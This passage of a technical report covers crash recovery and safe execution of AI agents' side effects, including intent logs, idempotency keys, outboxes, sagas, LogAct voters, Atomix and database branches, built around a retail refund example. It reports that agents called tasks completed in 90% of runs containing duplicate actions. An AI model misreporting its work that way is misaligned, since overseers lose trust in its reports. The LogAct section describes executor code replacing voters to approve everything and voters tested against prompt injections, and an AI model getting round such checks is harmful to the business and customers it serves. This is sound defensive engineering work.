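Their own records averaged 524 bytes, so the assumption is realistic for short entries that refer to longer texts elsewhere. The retailer, with 2,000 refunds a day and 20 events for each, would store far less, about 20 MB a day or 7.5 GB a year. Agents that work by looking at a screen need much more storage, because a thousand full screenshots take up hundreds of megabytes or more.

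Much of the repetition comes from the loop resending the whole context with each model call, so a log that keeps every call in full stores the first message every time. If each step adds 8 KB, a run of 100 calls produces about 40 MB, of which only 0.8 MB is new. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it by its hash removes the repetition and still lets an investigator rebuild what the model received.

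The agencies recommend storage-efficient methods rather than less logging. They also recommend several independent monitors that check agents' reports against system logs. AWS suggests keeping debugging logs for one to two weeks, operational logs for 30 to 90 days and compliance logs for one to seven years. It also advises preparing common searches before an incident.

Even a compact log is too long for a person to read in full. Having a model read it all would be expensive, and *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) calls this impractical. It proposes a cheap, rule-based filter that selects which actions a model should review. Reconciliation similarly reduces what people have to review, so an employee might start the morning with 60 unexplained changes instead of 10,000 entries. Length remains a serious problem for reasoning text, which can't be reconciled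 because there is no second record to match it against.

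## Recording an action before it runs

The nightly comparison finds an unrecorded change only after it has happened. The retailer can prevent many such changes by requiring the executor to store an intent record before it sends anything to Stripe or the database. After a crash, these records also show which actions were under way. Databases have protected their own data in a similar way for decades.

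### What agents can borrow from databases

The database keeps its change log through write-ahead logging. It records each change in the log before changing the data file, so it can redo the change after a crash. At COMMIT, it reports success only once the log entry is on disk.

Repeating the change is harmless, because an order set to "refunded" twice is still refunded. But an executor that resent every refund request in its log could pay customers twice. An agent can therefore copy the rule of logging each action before it runs, but not the automatic replay.

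*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) applies the rule to agents in a catalogue of 30 design decisions, based mostly on Joshi's own agent framework. The framework must log every call with side effects before the tool starts, and every result before displaying it. If a call has no result after a crash, the model receives the message "outcome unknown, check before repeating". Joshi tests this by killing the program at fixed points, for example while a tool is running. *L3M* (2026), which describes another agent framework, also requires the records to be in storage before any action they authorise leaves the program.

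A program normally hands data to the operating system, which writes it to disk a little later. Joshi's framework waits only for this handoff, which is enough to preserve the intent record if the program alone crashes. But a power failure before the data reaches the disk could erase the intent record of a payment that Stripe has already made. For payments, the executor should wait until the record is on disk, as the database does.

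This waiting probably doesn't slow refunds enough to matter. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) compared several versions of a program that carries out agents' tool calls. The version with every safeguard, including a durable log and checks after a crash, ran about a seventh as fast as the version with none. On the slower of two computers, it still carried out three actions a second, or about 259,000 a day. The retailer's 2,000 daily refunds involve only about 6,000 side effects.

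### When the log is unavailable

If the log's disk fills up or the network connection to it fails, the rule stops refunds. Microsoft's SQL Server, by contrast, keeps working by default when its audit log fails, although Microsoft's *Create a Server Audit and Server Audit Specification* warns that this can allow unrecorded activity. An administrator can have the server shut down instead. Microsoft's *CREATE SERVER AUDIT (Transact-SQL)* describes a middle option, in which the database rejects only the actions it is supposed to record.

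Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys, is stricter. According to HashiCorp's *Audit Devices*, once an administrator turns on auditing, Vault completes a request only after at least one log destination has stored the entry. If the only destination is blocked, Vault stops responding.

Official American rules lean towards stopping a system when its logging fails, but allow exceptions. ATO Pathways' *Shutdown System When Auditing Failures Occur* lists a requirement that application servers shut down by default when their log fails, unless availability is an overriding concern. Under the NIST rule reproduced in csf.tools' *AU-5*, organisations must alert named staff within a set time and then take measures chosen in advance. An extension of that rule, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AU-5(4) Shutdown On Failure*, includes a reduced mode of operation among those measures.

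A reduced mode suits the retailer best when the log is down. The agent can keep answering general questions while the executor refuses refunds, order changes and emails. If refunds arrive at an even rate, an hour's outage would delay about 83 of them, and most customers can wait an hour. If the executor kept running without the log, the retailer could not connect those refunds to a request or an approval. Attackers would also have a reason to break the log first.

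If a refund agent stops whenever it can't write to its log, anyone who can fill the log's disk can halt refunds. For some agents, stopping is also more dangerous than leaving a gap in the record. An agent that disconnects hacked computers from the network, for example, should probably keep working even when it can't log its actions.

With a second log destination, the retailer faces the choice less often, but it must set up that destination beforehand. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* gives an example in which a 390 MB log disk is full and Vault can't process the request to add another destination. The executor could also write intent records to its own disk and forward them once the log is back. This still satisfies the rule, but the records are lost if the machine fails before forwarding them.

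A log that works when an action starts may still fail before the action ends. Xu caused write errors at the stage where the program stores evidence of the result. The program left 75 of 100 actions unresolved, because it does not mark an action complete without that evidence. Leaving them unresolved is safer than recording a result without evidence, but the retailer then has to find out what happened, as it does after a crash.

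### A crash at each point of the refund

Suppose the executor crashes while handling Dana's $480. What recovery must do depends on when it happened:

| Moment of the crash | What the log contains | Has Stripe paid? | What recovery must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record | Nothing about a refund | No | Give the agent Dana's message again |
| After the intent record, before the request | The intent, perhaps with an approval | No | Wait for the approval, or find out whether Stripe has paid |
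| After the payment, before the result is in the log | The intent and the approval | Yes | Find out whether Stripe has paid |
| After the result is in the log | The intent, the approval and Stripe's reply | Yes | Continue with the order row and the email |

In the first case, the model may produce a different decision the second time, which does no harm because no money has moved. The crash may leave a partial intent record at the end of the log, which recovery can skip because the executor acts only on complete records.

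Dana's refund waited almost 14 minutes for an employee's approval, so a crash would most likely happen during that wait. *Why Agent Loops Fail in Production* (2026), an article by the database vendor Cockroach Labs, warns that a restart can erase a pending approval held only in the program's memory. If the approval request is in the log, the recovery process finds an intent without a decision and puts it back in the employee's queue.

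Once the employee has approved the refund, the log can no longer show whether Stripe paid it if the system crashes. The log contains the same intent and approval whether the crash came just before the request was sent or just after Stripe paid. The executor could log "sending now" before sending the request, and the absence of this entry would prove that it had sent nothing. But a crash can also come between that entry and the request, so the entry's presence wouldn't prove that the request was sent. No entry in the retailer's log can completely remove this uncertainty, because the payment happens at Stripe. *L3M* acknowledges the same limit in its design.

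If the retailer assumes that the payment failed, it may pay again, but if it assumes that the payment succeeded, Dana may get an email about money that never arrives. A lost network connection or a stop button can create the same uncertainty without a crash. In Joshi's tests, an attempt to stop a 30-second command produced the message "aborted before completion" at once, but the command kept running until it finished.

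If the framework restarts after the last kind of crash by giving the model only Dana's message, the model will probably request a second refund. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang et al., 2026) describes a system that avoids this by returning the recorded model outputs and tool results without running anything again. The refund agent could then resume from the order row.

### Idempotency keys and status queries

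An idempotency key is a unique value sent with a request, so that the receiver carries the request out only once however often it arrives. For Dana's refund, the messages would be:

```text
executor -> log      intent act-2, key 5d1f
executor -> Stripe   refund 48000 cents, key 5d1f
Stripe               returns the money and saves its reply under 5d1f
                     (the executor crashes before the reply arrives)

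executor -> log      looks up act-2, finds no result
executor -> Stripe   refund 48000 cents, key 5d1f
Stripe -> executor   saved reply: refund re_5Tn succeeded
executor -> log      result of act-2
```

If the first request never reached Stripe, the second one makes the payment. In both cases, Dana receives $480 once and the missing result is added to the log.

Stripe won't refund more than the customer paid, which also protects against a duplicate full refund. But if Dana had asked for only $100 back for a missing part, a repeated request without a key could pay her another $100.

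The executor has to follow the receiver's rules for keys. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* explains that the company compares a repeated request with the original and returns an error if the details differ, so the intent record must contain the exact request. In version 1 of its API, Stripe may delete a key once it is 24 hours old, and a request that reuses a deleted key starts a new refund. An executor that restarts after a weekend therefore can't rely on the key to prevent a duplicate refund.

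It can ask Stripe for the refunds on this payment and look for the action identifier in their metadata. This query also helps when the saved reply is a server error, which version 1 returns again on every retry. Adyen, another payment company, also suggests using webhooks to learn of a missing result. Webhooks are messages that the payment company's server sends to the retailer's server when something happens.

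A key makes it safe to repeat a request, but software still has to follow up after a crash to find out whether the action took effect. Xu showed this by crashing the test program just after an action had taken effect on a simulated system. A version with keys and a log, and no check of the system afterwards, never repeated an action but left the outcome unknown in all 100 trials. The version that did check determined the outcome in all 100. In a wider set of 200 crashes and repeated requests, versions without either protection repeated 117 actions.

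A status query without a key has a different weakness, which Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves mathematically. Suppose a request times out and the query finds no refund. The request may be lost, or it may still be on its way, and the executor can't tell these cases apart. If it always completes the task, it must eventually send a lost request again. It will then do the same for a request that is merely late:

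```text
T = longest time before the executor sends the request again
L = delay before a completed refund appears in a status query

The original takes effect more than T + L after the timeout
    -> the query finds nothing, and the customer gets two refunds
```

If no request can take longer than a known limit D, the executor can wait D + L, query, and then safely decide whether to repeat the request. Few services publish such a limit. An idempotency key makes the limit unnecessary, because the repeated request carries the same key as the original, even if the original arrives late.

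Li also tested nine models in 25,930 runs of simulated business tasks. When an action had taken effect and only the reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in 0.5% of cases, because they checked before trying again. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56% of cases. Waiting two minutes before checking solved the problem if every late request took 90 seconds. If the delay ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, the action ran exactly once in only 84% of runs, even with an hour's wait.

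A poor status query can be worse than none. Models duplicated about 30% of the unprotected actions whose status they could look up, but only 13% of those whose status they couldn't. When they couldn't look up the status, they usually checked with a person, who knew the answer.

### Where to make the key

The tool could let the model supply the key as one of its arguments, and models seem to do so when given the option. When Li let every action accept a key, agents attached one in 98% of the runs with a fault, and duplicates from late requests fell from 61% to 9%.

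The remaining duplicates show why the key should not be left to the model. A model writes each tool call anew, and nothing forces it to copy the old key exactly. When agents in Li's study repeated a late request, none of the 432 repeats with the original key caused a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of these ended in duplicates. In two cases the model made a new key, for instance by adding "-retry1" to the old one. Both produced duplicates, because the receiving service treats keys such as `5d1f` and `5d1f-retry1` as belonging to separate payments.

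The executor should generate the idempotency key when it writes the intent record, store it there and ignore any key from the model. Stripe recommends a random value without personal data. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* states that its libraries can generate keys and retry requests automatically. This helps with brief network faults, but a key held only in memory is lost in a crash.

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) instead calculates the key by hashing the agent's name, the type of action, its content and a rounded time. The executor can recalculate this key after a crash even if it never stored it. But the key changes if the model rewords an email or the retry falls into the next time period. Two genuine refunds of $40 on the same order could also get the same key, and the customer would receive only one.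 A random key in the intent record avoids these problems.

Even the executor's key does not prevent a duplicate if the executor treats a retry as a new action. After a timeout, the model may output `create_refund` again, and the executor would normally give this call its own intent record and key. The executor must therefore refuse a second refund on the same payment while the first is unresolved, and report to the model that the first refund's outcome is still unknown.

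The retailer should also check for retries that are hidden from the model, because many software libraries repeat failed requests automatically. In Li's tests, these retries cut the share of runs with exactly one execution from 72% to 50%. The retailer can't rely on the agent to report duplicates, because agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that contained one.

### Storing the change and the message together

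Idempotency keys don't keep the order row and the refund consistent. A database transaction can't include the Stripe request, so a crash after the commit but before the request can leave an order that shows a refund the system never requested.

The outbox pattern, which Richardson's *Pattern: Transactional outbox* describes for business software in general, gets around this. The executor doesn't call Stripe directly. It stores the request in a table of the same database, in the transaction that changes the order:

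```sql
BEGIN;
UPDATE orders SET status = 'refund_pending' WHERE order_id = 'A-20417';
INSERT INTO outbox (action_id, idempotency_key, receiver, request)
VALUES ('act-2', '5d1f', 'stripe',
        '{"payment_intent": "pi_7Kx", "amount": 48000}');
COMMIT;
```

A separate program, the relay, reads the table and sends the pending requests. If the executor crashes before COMMIT, neither the new status nor the request exists. After COMMIT both exist, so the relay can still send the request if the executor crashes. arc42's *transactional outbox* gives the example of a shop that marks an order as paid and notifies its shipping department, which gets the message even if the order service crashes right after the commit.

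When Stripe confirms the refund, a second transaction sets the order to "refunded" and puts the email in the outbox, so the email can't go out before the refund succeeds. If the remaining fields are added, the outbox row can also serve as the intent record, so the relay has nothing to send unless a record exists.

The pattern still needs the idempotency key because the relay may crash after Stripe has made the payment but before the relay marks the row as sent. It will then send the request again. Richardson's *Pattern: Transaction log tailing* notes that duplicates are also hard to avoid when the relay reads the database's change log instead of querying the table. If the mail service doesn't accept keys, Dana may get the email twice, which is better than losing it.

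For changes in its own database, the retailer can use a unique action identifier as the key. Cockroach Labs shows how PostgreSQL can skip a repeated insertion:

```sql
INSERT INTO refunds (action_id, order_id, amount_cents)
VALUES ('act-2', 'A-20417', 48000)
ON CONFLICT (action_id) DO NOTHING;
```

The outbox also means that the refund is still queued when the agent's tool call returns, so the agent should tell Dana that the refund will be sent, not that it has been sent.

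### LogAct

The outbox covers one database and the messages that depend on it. LogAct, Meta's design from April 2026, puts the whole agent on a log. Its components don't call one another. Each reads certain types of entry from a shared log and adds others:

| Component | Reads | Adds |
|---|---|---|
| Driver, which calls the model | Messages, results and refusals | What it sent to the model, the model's output and the intended action |
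| Voters, which check the action | Intended actions | Votes |
| Decider, which counts the votes | Votes | "Commit" or "abort" |
| Executor, which acts | Commits | Results |

People and other agents can add messages, and administrators can add policy entries, which change the voting rules. For the refund, the log might look like this:

```text
1  mail      Dana asks for $480 back
2  inf-in    text sent to the model
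3  inf-out   the model's output
4  intent    create_refund, pi_7Kx, 48000
5  vote      approve (passes on employee-0093's decision)
6  commit
7  result    refund re_5Tn succeeded
```

The log enforces permissions for each type of entry, so the executor, which may run code that the model has written, can't add a vote. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe what happens if a bad action gets past the voters. In the mildest case, it damages the outside system, but the log still matches what the executor did. If the code alters the executor, later results may be false. If the code can reach the voters, it can replace them and approve everything from then on. The team therefore runs the voters and decider on separate infrastructure under separate identities.

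Recovery differs by component. A restarted driver loads its last saved state and reads the log entries added since. Because the log contains the model's outputs, the driver can return to the same point without calling the model again. A new driver first adds an entry to the log that marks it as the current driver, after which the other components ignore any later intents from the old driver.

After a restart, the executor can't replay its log entries, because that might repeat a payment. Instead, it adds a special result to the log to record the restart, and the driver passes this to the model. The model then proposes ways to find out what happened, such as checking Stripe for the refund. The voters review these proposals like any other action. The old executor may still be running, so the receiving systems must either block it or handle repeated requests safely.

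Balakrishnan and colleagues tested the voters on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks while facing prompt injections. "Benign utility" is the share of tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Most of the tests used a model from 2024:

| Setup | Benign utility | Successful attacks | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 model, no voters | 81.4% | 48.2% | 6.7 s |
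| With a voter that applies fixed rules | 49.5% | 1.4% | 10.6 s |
| With a second voter, a model that can overrule the first | 78.4% | 1.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no voters | 91.8% | 0% | 13.3 s |

Two voters stopped nearly all attacks and lowered benign utility by three percentage points. The remaining attacks required only a reply, so the voters had no action to block. But the team had a model write the rules after looking at the 2024 model's runs on this benchmark. The result therefore shows that voters can stop attacks their rules cover, but it is weak evidence that they can stop new ones. The newer model did better without any voters, although the team suspects that its training included the benchmark.

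To test recovery, the team had an agent calculate checksums, short values that identify a file's contents, for 2,000 folders. Seven runs went normally, but the eighth was so slow that the team killed it after 1,184 folders. A second agent took about 31 seconds to read the first one's intended actions, count the finished results and find the inefficient code. It then finished the other 816 folders in 0.36 seconds. The team also had one agent read the logs of six others that were editing a large program. The group did 17% more work with 41% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process.

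The checksum test is impressive as diagnosis, but recovering a refund is harder. The output file showed exactly how far the first agent had got, and calculating a checksum twice is harmless. Balakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't guarantee that model-based recovery will leave a system in a clean state, or that a model-based voter will catch every unsafe action. For refunds, the retailer should use a fixed procedure with a key and a status query. Model-based recovery makes more sense for unforeseen actions, such as a half-finished data migration that has no written procedure.

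### Durable workflow systems

Companies already use durable workflow systems such as Temporal and Restate to resume interrupted programs. Balakrishnan and colleagues object that these systems require developers to plan both the steps and the undo actions in advance.

Temporal (2025) rejects the first half of this objection. In *Of course you can build dynamic AI agents with Temporal*, the company explains that only the code that coordinates the steps must run the same way every time. For an agent, this code can be a short loop, here simplified from Temporal's example:

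```python
while not finished(history):
    action = run_activity(ask_model, history)
    result = run_activity(action.tool, action.arguments)
    history.append((action, result))
```

In Temporal, an activity is a piece of work with an unpredictable result, such as a model call or a tool call. Temporal saves each activity's result in an event history. After a crash, it reruns the agent's loop from the beginning but takes the results of finished activities from the history. In the company's example, a travel agent crashes after booking flights to Whistler, Canada. If the agent started over, the model might choose Japan instead. Because the decision was saved, the agent goes on to look for hotels in Whistler.

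Temporal is right on this point, because the loop stays the same whichever tool the model picks. The company names OpenAI's Codex and Replit's Agent 3 as users. Its examples now include an agent loop whose set of tools can change and another that waits for human approval.

However, the event history has the same gap as any other log. If the program crashes after Stripe has paid but before Temporal has saved the result, the history shows an activity that started but never finished. Temporal normally retries the activity, which could pay Dana twice. The coordinating code should therefore create the idempotency key before it starts the refund activity, so that every attempt uses the same key.

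Temporal also doesn't check whether the model's decisions are right. By its own description, "whatever your LLM decides to do gets executed reliably", including a refund to the wrong customer. In LogAct, the voters can refuse such an action, but a company that uses Temporal has to add a policy gate before the tool's activity.

Temporal can resume an agent whose steps nobody planned in advance, but it can't supply an undo action for a step the model has just generated.

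## Delaying, grouping and undoing actions

Dana's refund involves three systems, and each can succeed or fail independently. An idempotency key prevents a second payment, but it doesn't correct an order that already shows "refund_pending" when Stripe rejects the request. The software around the agent can hold an action back until the rest of the task has succeeded, or undo it afterwards. Both approaches require the software to track which actions belong together.

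### Sagas

The standard method for undoing a group of actions comes from database research. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, dealt with transactions that run for hours or days and delay all other work on the same data. They split such a transaction into short ones, T1 to Tn, which commit separately. For each step the programmer also writes a compensation, a new action that offsets the step. The system then guarantees one of two outcomes:

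```text
every step succeeds:   T1, T2, ..., Tn
step j+1 fails:        T1, T2, ..., Tj, Cj, ..., C2, C1
```

The compensations run in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one.

A compensation does not necessarily return the database to its old state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a step reserves a seat on a flight, and its compensation subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't simply write back the old number, because other customers may have booked in the meantime. Dana's order needs the same care. If a clerk has corrected her address since the agent changed the status, restoring the whole old row would erase the correction. The compensation should change only the status, and only if nobody else has changed it:

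```sql
UPDATE orders SET status = 'paid'
WHERE order_id = 'A-20417' AND status = 'refund_pending';
```

If this statement changes no row, a person should look at the order.

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Set the order to "refund_pending" | Set it back to "paid" | Whatever other software did on reading the status |
| Return $480 through Stripe | Ask Dana to pay again | The loss, if she refuses |
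| Send the email | None | Dana's belief that the money is coming |

The retailer can send Dana a correction, but by then she may have spent the money on another machine. The email should therefore be the last step. Garcia-Molina and Salem point out that the last step of a saga needs no compensation. If the mail service is down after Stripe has paid, the retailer should keep trying to send the email instead of trying to get the $480 back. They call this forward recovery.

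However, only one step can be last, so if a task includes two emails to different people, the second can still fail after the first has been sent.

Sagas also require preparation that doesn't suit agents well. The system must still have the code for each compensation after a crash, so Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest storing it in the database before the step commits. The retailer can do this for `update_order`, which its own programmers wrote, but not for an SQL statement that a model has just composed.

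### How Atomix delays and groups actions

A saga acts first and repairs later, which is too late for an email. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, combine compensation with delay. Their software sits between the agent and its tools. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that names the resource a call touches, classifies the effect by how reversible it is, and supplies the compensation if there is one. A group of tool calls goes through these steps:

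1. Atomix runs a reversible action at once and notes how to undo it. It holds an irreversible action and tells the agent that the action is queued.
2. When every call has returned, the software that coordinates the agents seals the group. Any later attempt to add an action or a read cancels the whole group.
3. Atomix waits until no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive.
4. It checks whether the data that the agent read has changed since. It also runs any extra check that the company has attached, such as a policy rule.
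5. If everything is in order, Atomix commits, which means that it releases the held actions and treats the others as final. Otherwise it discards the held actions and runs the compensations in reverse order.

In Dana's case, the status change would run at once and the email would wait. The payment could run at once or wait, since Mohammadi and colleagues class refundable purchases as reversible at a cost and money transfers as irreversible. Holding the payment is safer, because the retailer can't recover the money without Dana's agreement.

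A drawback of holding an action is that the agent doesn't get the real reply. This hardly matters for an email. But if the agent orders a replacement machine and wants to tell Dana the delivery date, it can't learn the date while Atomix holds the order, so it would have to promise to send the date in a later message.

The third step uses a precise rule. Atomix gives each group a number, its epoch, and later groups get higher numbers. Each resource has a frontier, which is also a number. The coordinating software may raise a resource's frontier to e only after every group with an epoch below e that touches the resource has committed or been cancelled. For a group T:

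```text
R(T) = all resources that T read or changed
e(T) = highest epoch among those reads and changes

T may commit only if frontier(r) >= e(T) for every r in R(T)
```

Suppose Dana asks one agent to cancel an order, while a second agent is still working on her earlier request to change its delivery address:

```text
agent 1, epoch 5    reads the order (version 3) and cancels it
agent 2, epoch 6    reads the order (version 3) and changes the address

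frontier = 5        agent 1: 5 >= 5, so it commits; order is now version 4
                    agent 2: 5 < 6, so it waits
frontier = 6        agent 2: 6 >= 6, but it had read version 3
                    so Atomix restores the old address and agent 2 retries
```

On the second attempt, agent 2 finds the order cancelled and can tell Dana there is nothing to deliver. Without the rule, she might get one email confirming the cancellation and another confirming the new address. Locking each call separately wouldn't prevent this, because both agents read the order before either changes it.

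Mohammadi and colleagues simulated this conflict 100 times with four agents. About five conflicting changes per run went through with no protection or with a lock on each call, and none went through with Atomix. Locking the order for the whole task also prevented every conflict, but agents waited 112 milliseconds on average. The wait grows when an agent calls a model between reading and writing, because the order stays locked during the whole call.

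### What the tests of Atomix found

To test recovery, the team ran retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with GPT-4.1. They made tool calls fail at random, sometimes before the action took effect and sometimes just after. A task counted as a clean success only if it also left no duplicates or half-finished changes.

| Method | No faults, 10 tasks | 10% of calls fail, 30 tasks | 30% of calls fail, 30 tasks |
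|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint-replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

The six approaches include sagas, a form of locking and no protection. Checkpoint-replay, which restores the agent's saved state and runs the steps again, did about as well as Atomix. At the highest fault rate, it had 16 clean successes to Atomix's 17, a statistical tie. A larger run of 114 trials at the lower fault rate also showed no clear difference between them. The fault rates are deliberately extreme, so the percentages don't predict how a real support agent would perform.

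Emails separated the two methods. The team set up 500 cases in which the group had to be cancelled, for example because a tool failed or the data had changed, and counted how many emails went out anyway:

| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Checkpoint-replay | 200 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Two older methods also got zero after programmers wrote special code for the email tool. Atomix's main advantage over them is convenience, since an adapter takes 17 lines of code and the older methods need 30 or 50 lines for each tool.

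These results depend on conditions that a retailer would have to meet. Every call with a side effect must pass through an adapter, and the adapter must classify it correctly. When the team deliberately misclassified the irreversible email, 300 of the 500 invalid messages went out. Adapters that named too small a resource let 66 conflicts through in 200 trials. The coordinating software must also raise the frontiers correctly. The prototype runs as a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues don't claim that it runs each action exactly once across several machines that may crash.

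Two held actions still can't succeed or fail as one. Atomix releases them one after the other, so the refund may go through and the email fail. It records which action went out, but no software outside Stripe and the mail service can make both happen together. Like Temporal, Atomix doesn't check whether an action is right, and leaves that to a policy rule.

### Three other ways to group actions

Cordon, by Chen and colleagues, makes that judgement part of the commit. It treats the whole task as one group and checks how each result derives from earlier ones. In one case, a clean-up command stays inside a permitted folder but would delete far too many files. Cordon records the deletions without carrying them out, finds that their number exceeds the limit and drops them.

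It can do this because the agent works on a shadow copy, where it sees its own changes, and the real files don't change until the commit. Undoing the work means throwing the copy away, so nobody has to write a compensation. In 15 trials, this took a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its task every time. Restoring files with Git, the usual tool for tracking versions of code, left a median of 73 differences, partly because Git ignores files it hasn't been set to track. The agent couldn't continue in any of those trials. A more thorough Git clean-up worked in 12 of 15 trials and failed in the other three because it didn't restore file permissions.

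With Cordon, tasks took 31.4 seconds on average when a person approved every held action, compared with 25.6 seconds without it. The shadow copy covers files and some settings, but not the rows of a retailer's orders table. Once Cordon has released an outside action, it can only keep a record for whoever has to repair any damage.

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, let every action run at once and rely on repair. RAC logs each tool call. When one fails, it tries the call again, then looks for another tool that could do the job, and finally undoes all completed steps in reverse order. To find a compensation, it looks first in the developer's settings and then in the tool's description, for which the team proposes an addition to the Model Context Protocol:

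```json
{"name": "book_flight",
 "annotations": {"x-compensation-tool": "cancel_flight"}}
```

If neither provides an answer, RAC queries a language model. The team relied on the model in most of its tests. On τ²-bench, agents with RAC succeeded in 97% of airline tasks and 100% of retail tasks, compared with 82% and 90% without it. Handing the case to a person also counted as success if the agent left no side effects.

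In a harder test, the agent had to book flights for three people, but the third booking always failed, so it should have cancelled the other two. RAC did this in two of three runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in none of three with the stronger GPT-5.4. Six runs are too few to compare the models, but they show that a stronger model doesn't guarantee a correct undo.

RAC also assumes that a tool without a known compensation has no side effects. Perera and colleagues chose this because raising an error for every such tool would interrupt harmless work, such as printing a line of text. The assumption fails for the refund agent because `send_email` has a side effect but no compensation. The retailer's own list of tools, with each one classified by reversibility, would correct this.

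Letting a model plan in advance how to undo its actions can fail badly. The team compared RAC with SagaLLM, in which a model plans the whole task and its compensations beforehand. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code before it would run, so the comparison may be unfair to SagaLLM. In one run without limits, SagaLLM made ten new plans, used five million tokens and carried out 34,000 unnecessary compensations, each of which might have been a real charge at a payment company.

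Sun and colleagues group far fewer actions at a time. Their data agent works in cycles of exploring data, running code and checking the result. If a check fails, the agent discards that cycle's changes to its files and memory and tries again, at most twice. On KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks, the agent scored 74.6%, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model, but it needed more than twice as many coding steps. When the team left failed attempts in the files and memory, the score on one group of tasks fell from 90.0% to 78.3%. A failed attempt that stays in the model's context may therefore cause the next mistake, even if an undo has restored the data. The experiments involved no payments or emails, so they give no evidence about undoing those.

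| Design | What it groups | Where the undo comes from | What its tests measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | A phase of work that the developer defines | Developer, in each tool's adapter | Recovery from faults, conflicts between agents, invalid emails |
| Cordon | The whole task | The shadow copy, for local changes | Harmful tasks stopped, speed and completeness of rollback |
| Robust Agent Compensation | All tool calls in the log | Developer, tool description or model | Tasks completed, time and tokens |
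| Agentic Transaction | One cycle of exploring, running and checking | Discarded files and memory | Answers to data questions |

For refunds, the retailer should have its programmers write the compensations and hold the payment and the email until the checks are complete. A model could still draft a compensation when a programmer builds a new tool, because the programmer has time to test it. During a failure there is no time for testing, and the flight test suggests that a model can't reliably invent a compensation then.

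Designs like these are still unusual. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works about agents that keep information between tasks, and they call rollback "the rarest capability". Most of the research concerns how agents store and retrieve information, and much less concerns how to recover when that information is wrong. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

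### Trying changes on a branch

A compensation reverses one kind of action. A database branch lets an agent try almost any change to the data and throw the result away. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026), in *BranchBench*, define a branch as a named, isolated version of the database that can change independently while sharing as much unchanged data as possible with its parent. The team at Columbia University gives the example of an agent that adds loyalty tiers to a table of customers:

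1. The agent creates branch B1 and adds an empty column for the tier.
2. It creates B2 from B1 and fills the column from the customers' payment histories. Its tests show that almost everyone has landed in the lowest tier.
3. It goes back to B1, creates B3 and fills the column using different thresholds. This time the tests pass.
4. It merges B3 into the main database and deletes the other branches.

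The shop's customers never see the failed attempt. An ordinary transaction could also hide it, but one left open for hours keeps the database from clearing out old row versions. A transaction also can't keep B2 and B3 side by side for comparison.

Neon and Dolt build database branches in different ways, with different weaknesses. Neon marks a point in the database's change log and rebuilds the data from there, but it starts a new server for each branch. Dolt stores the data as a tree of small pieces, so a new branch is little more than a new pointer. Neon was 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and 1,500 times slower at switching between them, but Dolt's reads became 5 to 4,000 times slower as branches and changes accumulated.

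None of the six setups that Ang and colleagues tested could finish all five workloads within two hours. DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), a summary by the same laboratory, describes a 1,000-step search in which the agent keeps many branches open. Neon stopped after 33 steps because it reached its limit of 20 active branches. Dolt had completed 170 steps when it reached the time limit.

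Those tests date from March 2026, and the products are changing quickly. In June, DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026) acknowledged weak results on two kinds of query and set out to improve them. In September, *Git4Data* (2026) described a system on which 1,000 agents worked at once, each on its own branch, with negligible overhead per branch. When the data grew tenfold, a software development workload took 2.9 times as long. The system's own developers ran these tests, but the results suggest that the limits found in March come from particular products rather than from branching itself.

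A retailer whose agent tests one change to the customer table needs three branches rather than thousands, and existing products can handle that few. Merging is probably harder, because new orders keep arriving while the agent works on its copy. BranchBench leaves out other users, so its results don't cover such conflicts, and Neon had no merge function when the team compared the products. The retailer can avoid merging by using the branch only for testing. Once the tests pass, the executor runs the same statements on the live database and checks the number of changed rows before it commits.

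A branch also protects only the database. *Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a single web request that starts background jobs, calls outside services, writes files and changes database rows. An agent testing on a branch can pay out real money if it still holds the live Stripe key. The branch therefore needs Stripe's test key and a mail service that delivers nothing.

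The Columbia researchers want to make the agent's whole working environment reversible. DAPLab's *Statefork* (2026) explains why the usual tools are inadequate. Saving a container keeps its files and installed programs but loses the state of any running programs. A snapshot of a full virtual machine can keep that too, but it is too large and slow to take before every small step.

### Restoring the database from a backup

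If the agent has damaged the live database, the retailer may need a point-in-time restore, which requires a full backup and all the change log files written since. An administrator loads the backup and has the database replay the log up to a chosen moment, such as the minute before the damage.

Suppose an agent wrongly archived 18,204 orders at 14:02 and an employee notices at 15:00. Setting the live database back to 14:01 would repair those orders but erase an hour of genuine sales. It is usually better to restore the old state into a separate copy and take only the damaged values from it:

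```sql
UPDATE orders AS o SET status = old.status
FROM orders_at_1401 AS old
WHERE o.order_id = old.order_id
  AND o.status = 'archived'
  AND o.order_id IN (SELECT order_id FROM effect_records
                     WHERE run_id = 'run-91c2');
```

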